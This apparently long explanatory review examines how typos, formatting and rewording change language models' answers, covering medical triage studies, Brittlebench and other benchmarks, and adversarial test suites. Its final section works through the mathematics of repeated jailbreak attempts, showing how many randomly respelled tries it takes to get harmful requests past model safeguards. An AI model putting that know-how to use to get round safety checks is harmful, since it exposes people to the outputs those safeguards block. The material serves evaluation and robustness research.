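Doctors may also respond to how a patient writes, so the models' inconsistency needs a human comparison. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students the same triage questions. The researchers tested the effects of gender, hesitant and dramatic language, and AI-written conversations and summaries, but not typos or white space. The models were GPT-4, the two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med.

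When asked directly for a yes or no, the models almost never advised self-management and almost always recommended tests or other resources. The students advised self-management much more often, by about 37 percent on average. So the models usually erred by recommending too much care, which is easy to miss when discussing patients wrongly told to stay at home.

The study concludes that gender and style affected the models more than they affected the students. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. The students scored higher, but the measure also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that always answers "no" to self-management is perfectly consistent but scores zero, the lowest possible value. A model that answers "yes" in 2 percent of cases can score at most 0.14 bits, while a person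 who answers "yes" in 40 percent can reach 0.97. Since the models' answers were nearly all the same, their low scores are weak evidence of instability.

When a conversation or a summary replaced the original case, the students' recommendations changed about 20 percent more than the models' did. But no student saw two versions of one case, so some of the change in their recommendations is ordinary disagreement between people. MIT News quoted the researchers' early account of the follow-up and reported that the alterations didn't affect human clinicians' accuracy, but the published study measured the consistency of students' decisions, not their accuracy.

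*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) made a similar comparison with practising physicians and again found that gender and tone affected the models more than the physicians. It suggests that altered messages could lead models to create extra work for clinics, which is the opposite of the earlier warning. Together, these studies provide better evidence that advice changes than evidence of how it changes.

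Tests on newer models give mixed results, and most don't cover misspellings. In *GAPS* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same when clinical questions included redundant details, but much worse when they included a misleading premise. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* found nine models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's MedGemma, fragile when it altered examination questions. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) studied reworded clinical questions but left out step-by-step reasoning, which many current systems use by default. A hospital can't infer from these studies how a 2026 model would respond to a badly typed message.

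### Typos from real keyboards

The patient study covers one profession, one language and a crude kind of typo. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a more realistic typo generator for 12 languages. It replaces a letter with a neighbour on that language's keyboard, inserts a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It puts more errors in longer words and in the middles and ends of words. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, so that a typo doesn't change the correct answer.

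At least 15 people per language judged whether sentences with typos looked natural. For English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with 4.8 from a generator that ignored the keyboard. MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic.

MulTypo's errors also did less harm than those from the simpler generator. When 40 percent of words had errors, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters solved 42.7 percent of school mathematics problems with MulTypo's errors and 26.0 percent with the simpler generator's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen many real typos in training. If so, the random letters in the patient study probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary mistyping. The random changes were also quite frequent, since changing 3 percent of characters alters about 14 percent of five-letter words.

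The full experiment covered 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Typos had the least effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where Qwen's score barely changed when 10 percent of words had typos. On questions about a passage, Qwen's score fell from just over 50 to around 45 percent at the same rate. Scores fell most in mathematics, where the instruction-trained Gemma models dropped from about 48 to 33 percent with typos in 40 percent of words.

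The numbers in the mathematics problems were intact, so the models probably misread the small words that show what to do with the numbers, such as "each", "left" or "half as many" (though MulTypo may also protect some of these). Unlike a passage, which often repeats its main point, a mathematics problem usually gives each condition once, and an early misreading carries through every later step.

The effect of model size was less consistent. The table shows how much of its score each group of instruction-trained models lost when 10 percent of words had typos, averaged over tasks and languages.

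| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

In two model families, larger models lost less accuracy to typos than smaller ones, but the largest Qwen model lost as much as the smallest. A larger model is probably better at recovering misspelled words, but it also answers harder questions correctly, and those may depend on more details. On a set of 60 competition problems per language, typos affected larger Qwen models less than smaller ones, but the larger models still lost accuracy as typos increased.

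Giving the models more solved examples raised their scores, up to about three examples for Gemma and Qwen, but didn't narrow the gap between clean and misspelled questions. A model can learn the task and the answer format from examples, but not which word "coorless" stands for. Instruction training didn't close the gap either, and some instruction-trained models lost more points on misspelled questions than their base versions did.

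Differences between languages were large, as the losses with typos in 10 percent of words show. A minus sign means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
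| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training text and the Latin alphabet. The Hindi and Bengali results mostly fit this, but models did well in Greek, which uses a different alphabet, and two model families did badly in Russian despite abundant training text. Qwen was also not most robust in English. The set of tasks varied by language, which could explain some of these exceptions. A clinic that serves Bengali speakers can safely conclude little from English results about how its patients' typos will affect the system.

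### Why models cope as well as they do

Most messages in the patient study got the same advice with and without typos. This is partly because early layers rebuild words from damaged pieces, and partly because few English words differ only in the order of their letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* examined the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and found that only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words (0.12 percent) could be confused with another word when their inner letters were scrambled. When the order of all letters was ignored, so that "silent" and "listen" became the same, the share was 1.27 percent.

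The share of running text is larger, because some of the colliding words are very common. The 1,372 words occur about 1,800 times each on average, or 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, so one word in 40 could be ambiguous after scrambling. But when BERT had to fill a gap in an otherwise clean sentence by choosing between the colliding words, it chose correctly in 96.6 percent of 2.55 million sentences.

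The researchers also trained three small BERT models from scratch, one on normal Wikipedia text and two on text with the letters of each word sorted. Sorting reduced performance less than they expected, so the sorted letters still contained most of the information these models needed.

Medical terms can benefit in the same way. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) cites a clinical language model, PhenoBCBERT, that still recognised medical concepts after random letters were changed. A misspelled "levothyroxine" is recognisable, but some drug names resemble each other. Hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure, and "I took my hydra-something this morning" could refer to either.

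### Correcting the spelling first

One defence is to correct a message's spelling before the model reads it. An early corrector used a network that predicted each intended word from its first letter, its last letter and the letters between them in any order. According to *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, later researchers placed this corrector in front of a model that classified text as positive or negative, which made the system more resistant to several kinds of misspelling.

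That evidence predates modern chatbots, which already correct most simple errors. A separate corrector would help most with small models and with languages in which a model handles typos badly, but good correctors may be scarce in those languages. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test running messages through a corrector before giving them to their models, so its effect on medical advice is unknown.

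The results suggest that an ordinary spelling corrector would miss much of the problem. Lower case and extra white space increased wrong advice to self-manage more than typos did, and such a corrector does not fix either. Software can remove repeated spaces with little risk, but it has to guess when it rejoins a word split by a space or restores capitals.

A spelling corrector also can't reliably detect an error that produces another real word. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* includes such errors in its tests, for example "decease" for "disease" and "deed" for "did". A corrector that looks only for unknown words will miss both. One that uses context may catch them but will sometimes replace a correct word, and neither kind is likely to catch a mistyped dose.

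Spelling correction can introduce errors. Rare drug names are missing from ordinary dictionaries, so a corrector might replace "voxelotor", a drug for sickle cell disease, with a more familiar word. It might also change a misspelled "hydroxizine" to a different drug with a similar name. The corrected message gives the model no sign that anything was unclear, whereas the original spelling might have led it to ask what the patient meant.

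A clinic that automatically corrects patients' messages should leave drug names, doses and dates unchanged, keep the original message next to the corrected one, and ask the patient about any ambiguous drug name. It can also run the model on both versions and send the case to a clinician when the advice differs. This requires a second run and can't catch an error that both versions share, but it would flag many of the cases in which spelling alone changed the advice.

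## Brittlebench: how far scores depend on wording

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Each question normally has only one wording, so the scores don't show whether a model would do as well if people typed the questions in their own way, or whether a different model would rank first with another wording.

### From one typo to hundreds of phrasings

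Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the invariance test from software engineering to language models as part of a testing method called CheckList. The tester needs pairs of inputs that should get the same answer but doesn't need to know the correct answer, so almost any collection of real text will do.

For example, swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines, such as turning "no thanks" into "no thakns", changed whether the tweet was classified as positive, negative or neutral in 5.6 percent of cases with Microsoft's commercial service, 10.2 percent with Google's and 10.4 percent with Amazon's. The test measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that called every tweet neutral would pass perfectly because its answer would never change.

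In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied the template around a question (the labels, colons and line breaks that show a model where a passage ends and where its answer should begin). They wrote a small grammar that produces equivalent templates by changing separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering while keeping the words. Their program, FormatSpread, searches a sample of these templates for the highest and lowest accuracy and reports the difference, which they call the spread.

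With ten prompt templates for each of 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst templates was 7.5 points across several LLaMA 2 and Falcon models. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters. In one task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent. Guessing would normally score far above 4 percent, so the colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

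The template could also decide which model looked better. When one of the two larger LLaMA 2 models led the other by at least 2 points, switching to another template put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14 percent of the time. Spreads from different studies are hard to compare because a spread can only grow as researchers try more templates.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reworded the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 wrote more than 200 paraphrases for a typical task, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. The study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million test items. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of one Flan-T5 model by 28 percent on average and raised the score of a larger Flan-T5 by 46 percent.

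The T0pp example is an extreme case, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the pairs of paraphrases whose results differed most and tested each paraphrase on only 100 items. But the paraphrases made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis. The researchers recommended testing several phrasings and summarizing the scores in a way that fits the purpose. A developer who can pick the instruction for a product may want each model's best score, while someone measuring general robustness needs to know how each model does across many phrasings.

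### What Brittlebench adds

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, changed both the questions and the text around them, and included two then-recent commercial models. It also proposed a way to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Its 15 changes fall into four families.

| Family | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
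| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | Different words, different sentence structure, or free rewriting, all by GPT-4o |

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logic). The other two, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics), require free-form answers. The main models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 8 or 70 billion.

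Some of the word-level changes were severe. By default, each word had a 50 percent chance of receiving typos, a higher rate than in the MulTypo tests. Another program inserted one to ten extra spaces after 10 percent of all characters. At that rate, about a third of five-letter words would be split.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as semantics-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. To check this, they had GPT-5 compare 2,400 original questions with their altered versions, covering the four changes most likely to damage the meaning: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 classified 99.8 percent as keeping all the crucial information. The five failures involved details such as a broken "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

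The true share may be lower. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94.0 percent of cases. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a loss of information, most of the disagreements were probably cases where the experts did. The experts and GPT-5 also had the original question next to the altered one, which makes a garbled word much easier to read, whereas the tested models had only the altered version.

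### Separating difficulty from wording

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of its wording. To separate these causes, Romanou and colleagues tested each model on every variant of every question and scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. They then split the variance of these scores, a measure of how much they differ from their average, into two parts.

Let p be the share of variants on which the model answers a given question correctly. Let m be the average of p over all questions, and q the average of p². The split takes three steps:

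- The variance of a set of ones and zeros is its average minus the square of its average. Over all answers, this gives a total variance of m − m².
- Within one question, the same rule gives p − p². This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and highest if it is right half the time. The average over all questions is m − q, the part due to wording.
- The values of p also differ from one question to another. Their variance is q − m², the part due to difficulty.

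The two parts add up to the total, because (m − q) + (q − m²) = m − m². Brittleness is the wording part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in five variants. It gets the first two right in all five variants, the third in three, and the fourth in none.

| Question | Share correct (p) | p² | Variance within the question (p − p²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
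| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The total variance is 0.65 − 0.65² = 0.2275. The difficulty part is 0.59 − 0.4225 = 0.1675 and the wording part is the remaining 0.06, so brittleness is 0.06 / 0.2275, or about 26 percent.

Brittleness is the wording part's share of the total, so it can rise even if the model is no more sensitive to wording. If the model in the example learned to answer the fourth question correctly in every variant, its accuracy would improve and the wording part would stay at 0.06, but the total would fall to 0.09 and brittleness would rise to 67 percent. Comparisons between models should therefore include the wording part as well as brittleness.

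Guessing also raises the share. A model that guesses among four options answers each question correctly in about a quarter of its variants, so no question looks much harder than another and nearly all the variance counts as brittleness.

Brittleness was roughly half for most of the open models and somewhat more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty mattered more on the other four multiple-choice sets. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, which leaves wording as the main difference. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is hard enough that the smaller models probably guessed on many questions.

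The researchers also ran each variant only once. GPT-5 can give different answers to an identical prompt, and in the split these differences are counted as an effect of wording. The wording part is therefore an upper bound, and repeated runs of the same variant would show how much too high it is. The wording part also depends on which changes the researchers chose, since harsher ones would raise it.

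### How much the scores fell

The table shows each model's average score on the six multiple-choice benchmarks with the original questions, and how many points it lost with the most harmful change in each family.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
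| Qwen3, 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, and model size made little difference. Claude's largest loss came from extra spaces and GPT-5's from typos. The table overstates the typical effect because it gives the worst of six word-level changes. The average loss across all six was about 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The results varied so much between benchmarks that they don't show GPT-5 is more fragile than Claude. The 95 percent confidence interval for the worst word-level loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2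 for GPT-5.

The smallest Llama model lost 21.61 points when Romanou and colleagues put quotation marks around the prompt, which is the drop of about 21 percent they report in their summary. Adding a persona lowered the same model's score by 14.78 points. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and it raised the average scores of both Llama 3.1 models. This may be because GPT-4o's rewriting makes questions more uniform and easier for a model to read.

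The effects of these changes can also compound. Applying two changes in turn to MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters by up to about 45 percent, and the result depended on their order.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, including cases where only two nearly equal models traded places. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. So typos usually left the ranking mostly intact, while added line breaks often changed it considerably. This comparison did not include the commercial models.

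Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and regard its scores as a lower bound on what it can do. On the original questions, it scored below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which suggests that this setting lowered its scores. The results for both commercial models are also dated, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced them.

### How much of this comes from scoring

A model can answer a reworded question correctly and still be marked wrong if the scoring program can't recognise the answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies arose this way. Many studies of multiple-choice questions compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options, such as "A" and "B", and take the highest, without reading a reply. This can go wrong when a template leads the model to start its answer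 with something other than an option. Other studies accept only an exact string of text.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers in the usual ways and also had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent with the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points between templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the usual scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

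A judge isn't always necessary. For competition mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. Sclar and colleagues had already found that the scoring method matters. In their tests, 24 percent of single changes to a template moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the program looked for the exact answer at the start of a reply, but only 11 percent did when it compared the probabilities of the options.

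The effect persisted with better scoring. On GPQA, the judge raised the rank correlation for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those from GPQA, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues treat these results as evidence of stability because average scores hardly moved. But individual answers can change while the average stays stable, as in the study of patients' messages. A stable average may be enough for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a patient who asks a question in one wording will get the right answer.

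Their study also changed only the templates, not the questions. Better scoring can't fix a wrong answer caused by a misspelling in the question, so the objection applies less to typos than to padding.

Brittlebench lets a model reason in writing instead of using the probability method. The prompt asks the model to put its chosen letter between two answer tags, where a program reads it. A model that omits the tags presumably loses the point even if its answer is right. This may well explain the worst results with padding. When the prompt also contained solved examples, padding with quotation marks lowered the smallest Llama model's score to 10.67 percent. Guessing would score roughly 20 to 25 percent on most of these benchmarks, so many of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the program could read.

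The scoring program's failure to read some answers might explain as much as half of the accuracy Claude lost to word-level changes. Typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by 2.8 points in a separate analysis where Romanou and colleagues left out questions with unreadable answers. Not all of the difference comes from unreadable answers, because the separate analysis also pooled the remaining questions and so gave more weight to the larger benchmarks.

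In the same analysis, written reasoning reduced the loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 judged the quality of the reasoning and rated it slightly lower on the altered questions.

On the two benchmarks with free-form answers, some changes went beyond surface form. Word-level changes lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. Models copied the damaged words into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran. Splitting a name that a program depends on arguably changes the task, and only the multiple-choice questions were checked for changes in meaning. On GSM8K, padding lowered the same model's score from 65.1 to 20.5 percent, even though the wording of the problems stayed the same. Romanou and colleagues attribute this drop to unstable reasoning, but they don't rule out that unreadable answers caused it.

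Unreadable answers still matter, because software that processes a model's replies automatically will fail on them too. A developer can fix the format with stricter instructions or a program that accepts more formats, but neither will fix errors in how the model interprets the question.

### Why equivalent wordings give different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in a model's internal values. They gave small open models, with up to 4 billion parameters, pairs of prompts with the same meaning and measured the distance between the two sets of values at each layer. If the distance is small, they reasoned, the two outputs can't differ much:

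change in the log probability of an answer ≤ gradient × distance

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the internal values. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the distance grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the limit on the right-hand side rose. They also trained an image classifier for comparison, which mostly drew pictures of the same class together. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, and therefore have to learn each wording separately.

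The inequality is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high limit allows a large change in the output but doesn't cause one, and the formula is an approximation that holds only for small distances. Liu and Chu also forced the internal values for two prompts to be equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity. This shows that the differences matter, but nearly identical internal values would be expected to produce similar outputs. It is still not known why training produces the spread.

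Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied the prompts instead. They started with 12,000 instructions and had one model write ten variants of each. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. The higher an instruction's average score, the less its scores varied between variants (R² = 0.70). The researchers call this a scaling law, but part of it follows from the scoring scale, since the scores for an instruction that averages 95 out of 100 have little room to vary.

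The stable, high-scoring instructions contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites prompts in this style, for instance by changing "check the inputs" to "validate function parameters". On programming tasks, the rewritten prompts reduced the variation in scores by 40.7 percent without lowering the average. Rewriting prompts this way is easy, but it also makes the request more precise. Some of the original variation may therefore have come from real ambiguity, which a good assistant could interpret in several ways.

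### Training a model to ignore the wording

Developers can also make answers depend less on wording without changing the model. One method is to ask the same question in several phrasings and combine the answers. Another is to first give the model an empty input, such as "N/A", to see which answers it favours regardless of the question, and then correct for that preference. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, points out that such methods add work for every new task or question and leave the model itself as sensitive as before.

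The simplest training method is to show the model each example in several phrasings. For each phrasing, training computes a gradient, the direction and amount by which to adjust each parameter, and then applies the average of these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57 percent of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

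His remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a method for merging separately trained models. For each parameter, it discards very small adjustments, finds the direction of change that most phrasings produce, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −2, the ordinary average is +1, while Prompt-TIES uses +2.5. A second version, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random rather than by size, and enlarges the rest to compensate.

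Sadrieh compared both versions with existing training methods on four models from two families. In models where training adjusted all the parameters, the new methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on several phrasings raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce this variance.

Two more elaborate methods did no better on variance. One penalises the model when its answers to two phrasings differ. The other trains the model to produce similar internal values for equivalent prompts, which is the remedy that Liu and Chu's explanation would suggest. Sadrieh found that neither method's benefits carried over from the training data to new tasks. The second method mostly made internal values more similar for examples with the same answer, rather than for different phrasings of the same example.

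The thesis also helps explain why Hua and colleagues found stable averages but unstable answers. On average, 54 percent of the variation in Sadrieh's results came from the combination of a particular phrasing and example, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for all examples. Searching for one good template can't solve the problem, because a template that helps with one question may hurt performance on another.

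Sadrieh's methods address differently phrased instructions. He did not train on questions with misspelled words or stray spaces, which lowered scores most consistently in Brittlebench. Training a small Llama model on text split into tokens in varied ways made it much more robust, so a similar approach might work for typing errors, but a developer would need to test it on errors and tasks not included in the training.

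## Adversarial test suites: the worst of many variants

A model that loses only a few points on average when researchers change the wording can still fail against someone who tries many wordings, because only one has to work. AdvGLUE and PromptBench, two early adversarial test suites, tested models that are now obsolete, but their results show how hard it is to find a model's worst case without changing the meaning of the text.

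### AdvGLUE

GLUE is a set of language tests on which the best models of 2021 scored above 90 percent. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 existing attacks to five GLUE tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. Five attacks change words, mainly through typos and synonyms. Another five restructure sentences or add irrelevant text, such as a random web address. The other four are collections of difficult examples that people wrote or produced from templates.

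A typical word-level attack ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the model's answer, then replaces the most important ones. In one film review, changing "bubble" to "bybble" turned the verdict from positive to negative. The search needs a model to attack, so Wang and colleagues used three stand-ins for the models they would test later: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models.

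A program then filtered the results, keeping a variant only if it fooled all three surrogates and changed no more than 15 percent of the words. Five crowd workers answered each remaining variant, and it stayed in the test if at least four gave the original answer. The table shows what happened to the word-level variants that had fooled the model they targeted, averaged over the five tasks.

| Outcome | Share of variants |
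|---|---|
| Did not fool the other surrogates | 54.6% |
| Changed too many words | 25.9% |
| Crowd workers disagreed about the answer | 7.7% |
| Crowd workers agreed on a different answer | 4.6% |
| Kept | 7.2% |

Crowd workers rejected about 12 percent of all variants, which was 63 percent of those they saw (54 to 71 percent, depending on the task). According to the paper's summary, around 90 percent of the variants changed the meaning or misled people. That figure overstates the problem because most of the rejected variants never reached a person, and failing to fool a second model doesn't show that a variant's meaning changed.

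Typos preserved meaning better than synonyms did. Crowd workers rejected 22 to 54 percent of the typo variants and 57 to 78 percent of those from TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms. Even some published examples are doubtful. In one, a question about people who have "influenced" your life was changed to ask about people who have "infected" it.

Even the best model on the final test, DeBERTa, averaged only 60.9 percent, down from 92.7 percent on the original GLUE. ELECTRA fell from 93.2 to 41.7 percent, although it was not one of the surrogates. Training methods meant to improve robustness helped little, and one lowered BERT's score.

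A developer can't use these scores to estimate how often a typo causes an error, because every word-level variant in the test had already fooled three models. Part of the drop is also unrelated to surface form. DeBERTa scored 74.9 percent on the typos but only 22.8 percent on sentences that people had written to fool models, and many of those sentences require harder reasoning.

### PromptBench

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered instructions such as "calculate the answer to the following problem" rather than the questions that follow them. The study was originally called PromptBench, a name now used for a broader software library described in *PromptBench* (2023). One instruction can precede hundreds of questions, so a single bad variant can lower the score on a whole test. The study searched for the change that caused the most error across all the questions, which took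 about 100 passes through each dataset on average.

Two of the seven attacks add typos, two replace words, and two append irrelevant text. The seventh writes the instruction in another language and translates it back into English. Together they produced 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets.

PromptBench used software to reject typo and synonym variants that strayed too far from the original. Five volunteers then compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85 percent acceptable. That rate is much higher than AdvGLUE's, probably because the volunteers saw the original and judged only whether the meaning was the same, while AdvGLUE's crowd workers had to agree on an answer. But the volunteers accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", and another published variant is an instruction to "calculate the address" to a problem.

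Replacing words lowered performance the most, by a relative average of 31 or 33 percent depending on the attack. Typos lowered it by 17 or 21 percent, and irrelevant text by 11 or 12 percent. Vicuna lost 69 percent of its performance, Llama 2 lost 51 percent, ChatGPT 18 percent and GPT-4 8 percent.

The highest and lowest of these figures are both unreliable. Vicuna scored 21 percent on film reviews with the original instructions, while guessing would have scored about 50, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of its replies even before the attack. Searching for GPT-4's weaknesses was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the variants that had worked on ChatGPT. Such variants often lose their effect on another model. Those written for ChatGPT lowered the performance of two Google models by no more than 8 percent with any attack. GPT-4 might have done much worse on variants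 chosen to exploit its own weaknesses.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that each try at a harmful request has the same chance p of getting past a model's safeguards, and that the tries are independent. As in the earlier example of 20 rewordings, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 percent with 100 tries and 99.995 percent with 10,000. A developer who tested each request once would probably call this model safe.

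Some requests are much harder to break than others. A Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies between requests. It covers values between 0 and 1 and has average a / (a + b). Its density at p is p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), divided by a constant B(a, b) that makes the total probability 1. When a is small, many requests have a p very close to zero.

A request with chance p withstands N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all requests gives the share that remain unbroken:

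share unbroken = (1 / B(a, b)) ∫₀¹ p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+N−1) dp = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

The N tries only raise the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral has the same form as the constant, with b + N in place of b. The constant can also be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers: B(a, b) = Γ(a) Γ(b) / Γ(a + b). Substituting this gives

share unbroken = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

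The first bracket doesn't depend on N, and the second approaches N^(−a) as N grows, so the unbroken share falls roughly as the power law N^(−a). Intuitively, most requests still unbroken after N tries have a p below about 1/N, and there are more of these when a is smaller.

The table shows how much this matters. In every column, the average chance of success on one try is 0.1 percent.

| Tries per request | Same p for all requests | Beta(1, 999) | Beta(0.3, 299.7) |
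|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% broken | 0.1% broken | 0.1% broken |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 65% |

A test with one try per request can't distinguish these three models, and a test with 100 tries barely can. But a persistent attacker would succeed on nearly every request to the first model and about two thirds of requests to the third.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same exponent for the negative logarithm of the share broken, which nearly equals the share unbroken once most requests have been broken. They also prove that, with many tries, a power law appears whenever the density of p near zero follows a power of p, and essentially only then. The Beta distribution is one example.

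In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found such a power law for harmful requests that a program had randomly respelled. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that individual requests followed the formula for a fixed p, and that the power law appeared only in the average. The exponents for six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were between 0.26 and 0.49. At an exponent of 0.3, an attacker needs ten times as many tries to halve the number of requests that have not yet succeeded.

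A small Llama 3 model was an exception. Attackers got it to comply with every request within 10,000 tries, so no very hard requests slowed the average down.

The tries weren't fully independent, because they ran in batches of 60 and stopped after a success. Also, 10,000 tries can't distinguish a request that the model would answer one time in a million from one that it would never answer, so nobody knows whether the curves continue or level off.

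### Repeated attempts in the system cards of 2026

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. In the 2026 cards, the figures for repeated attempts are mostly for prompt injection, not jailbreaks by the user.

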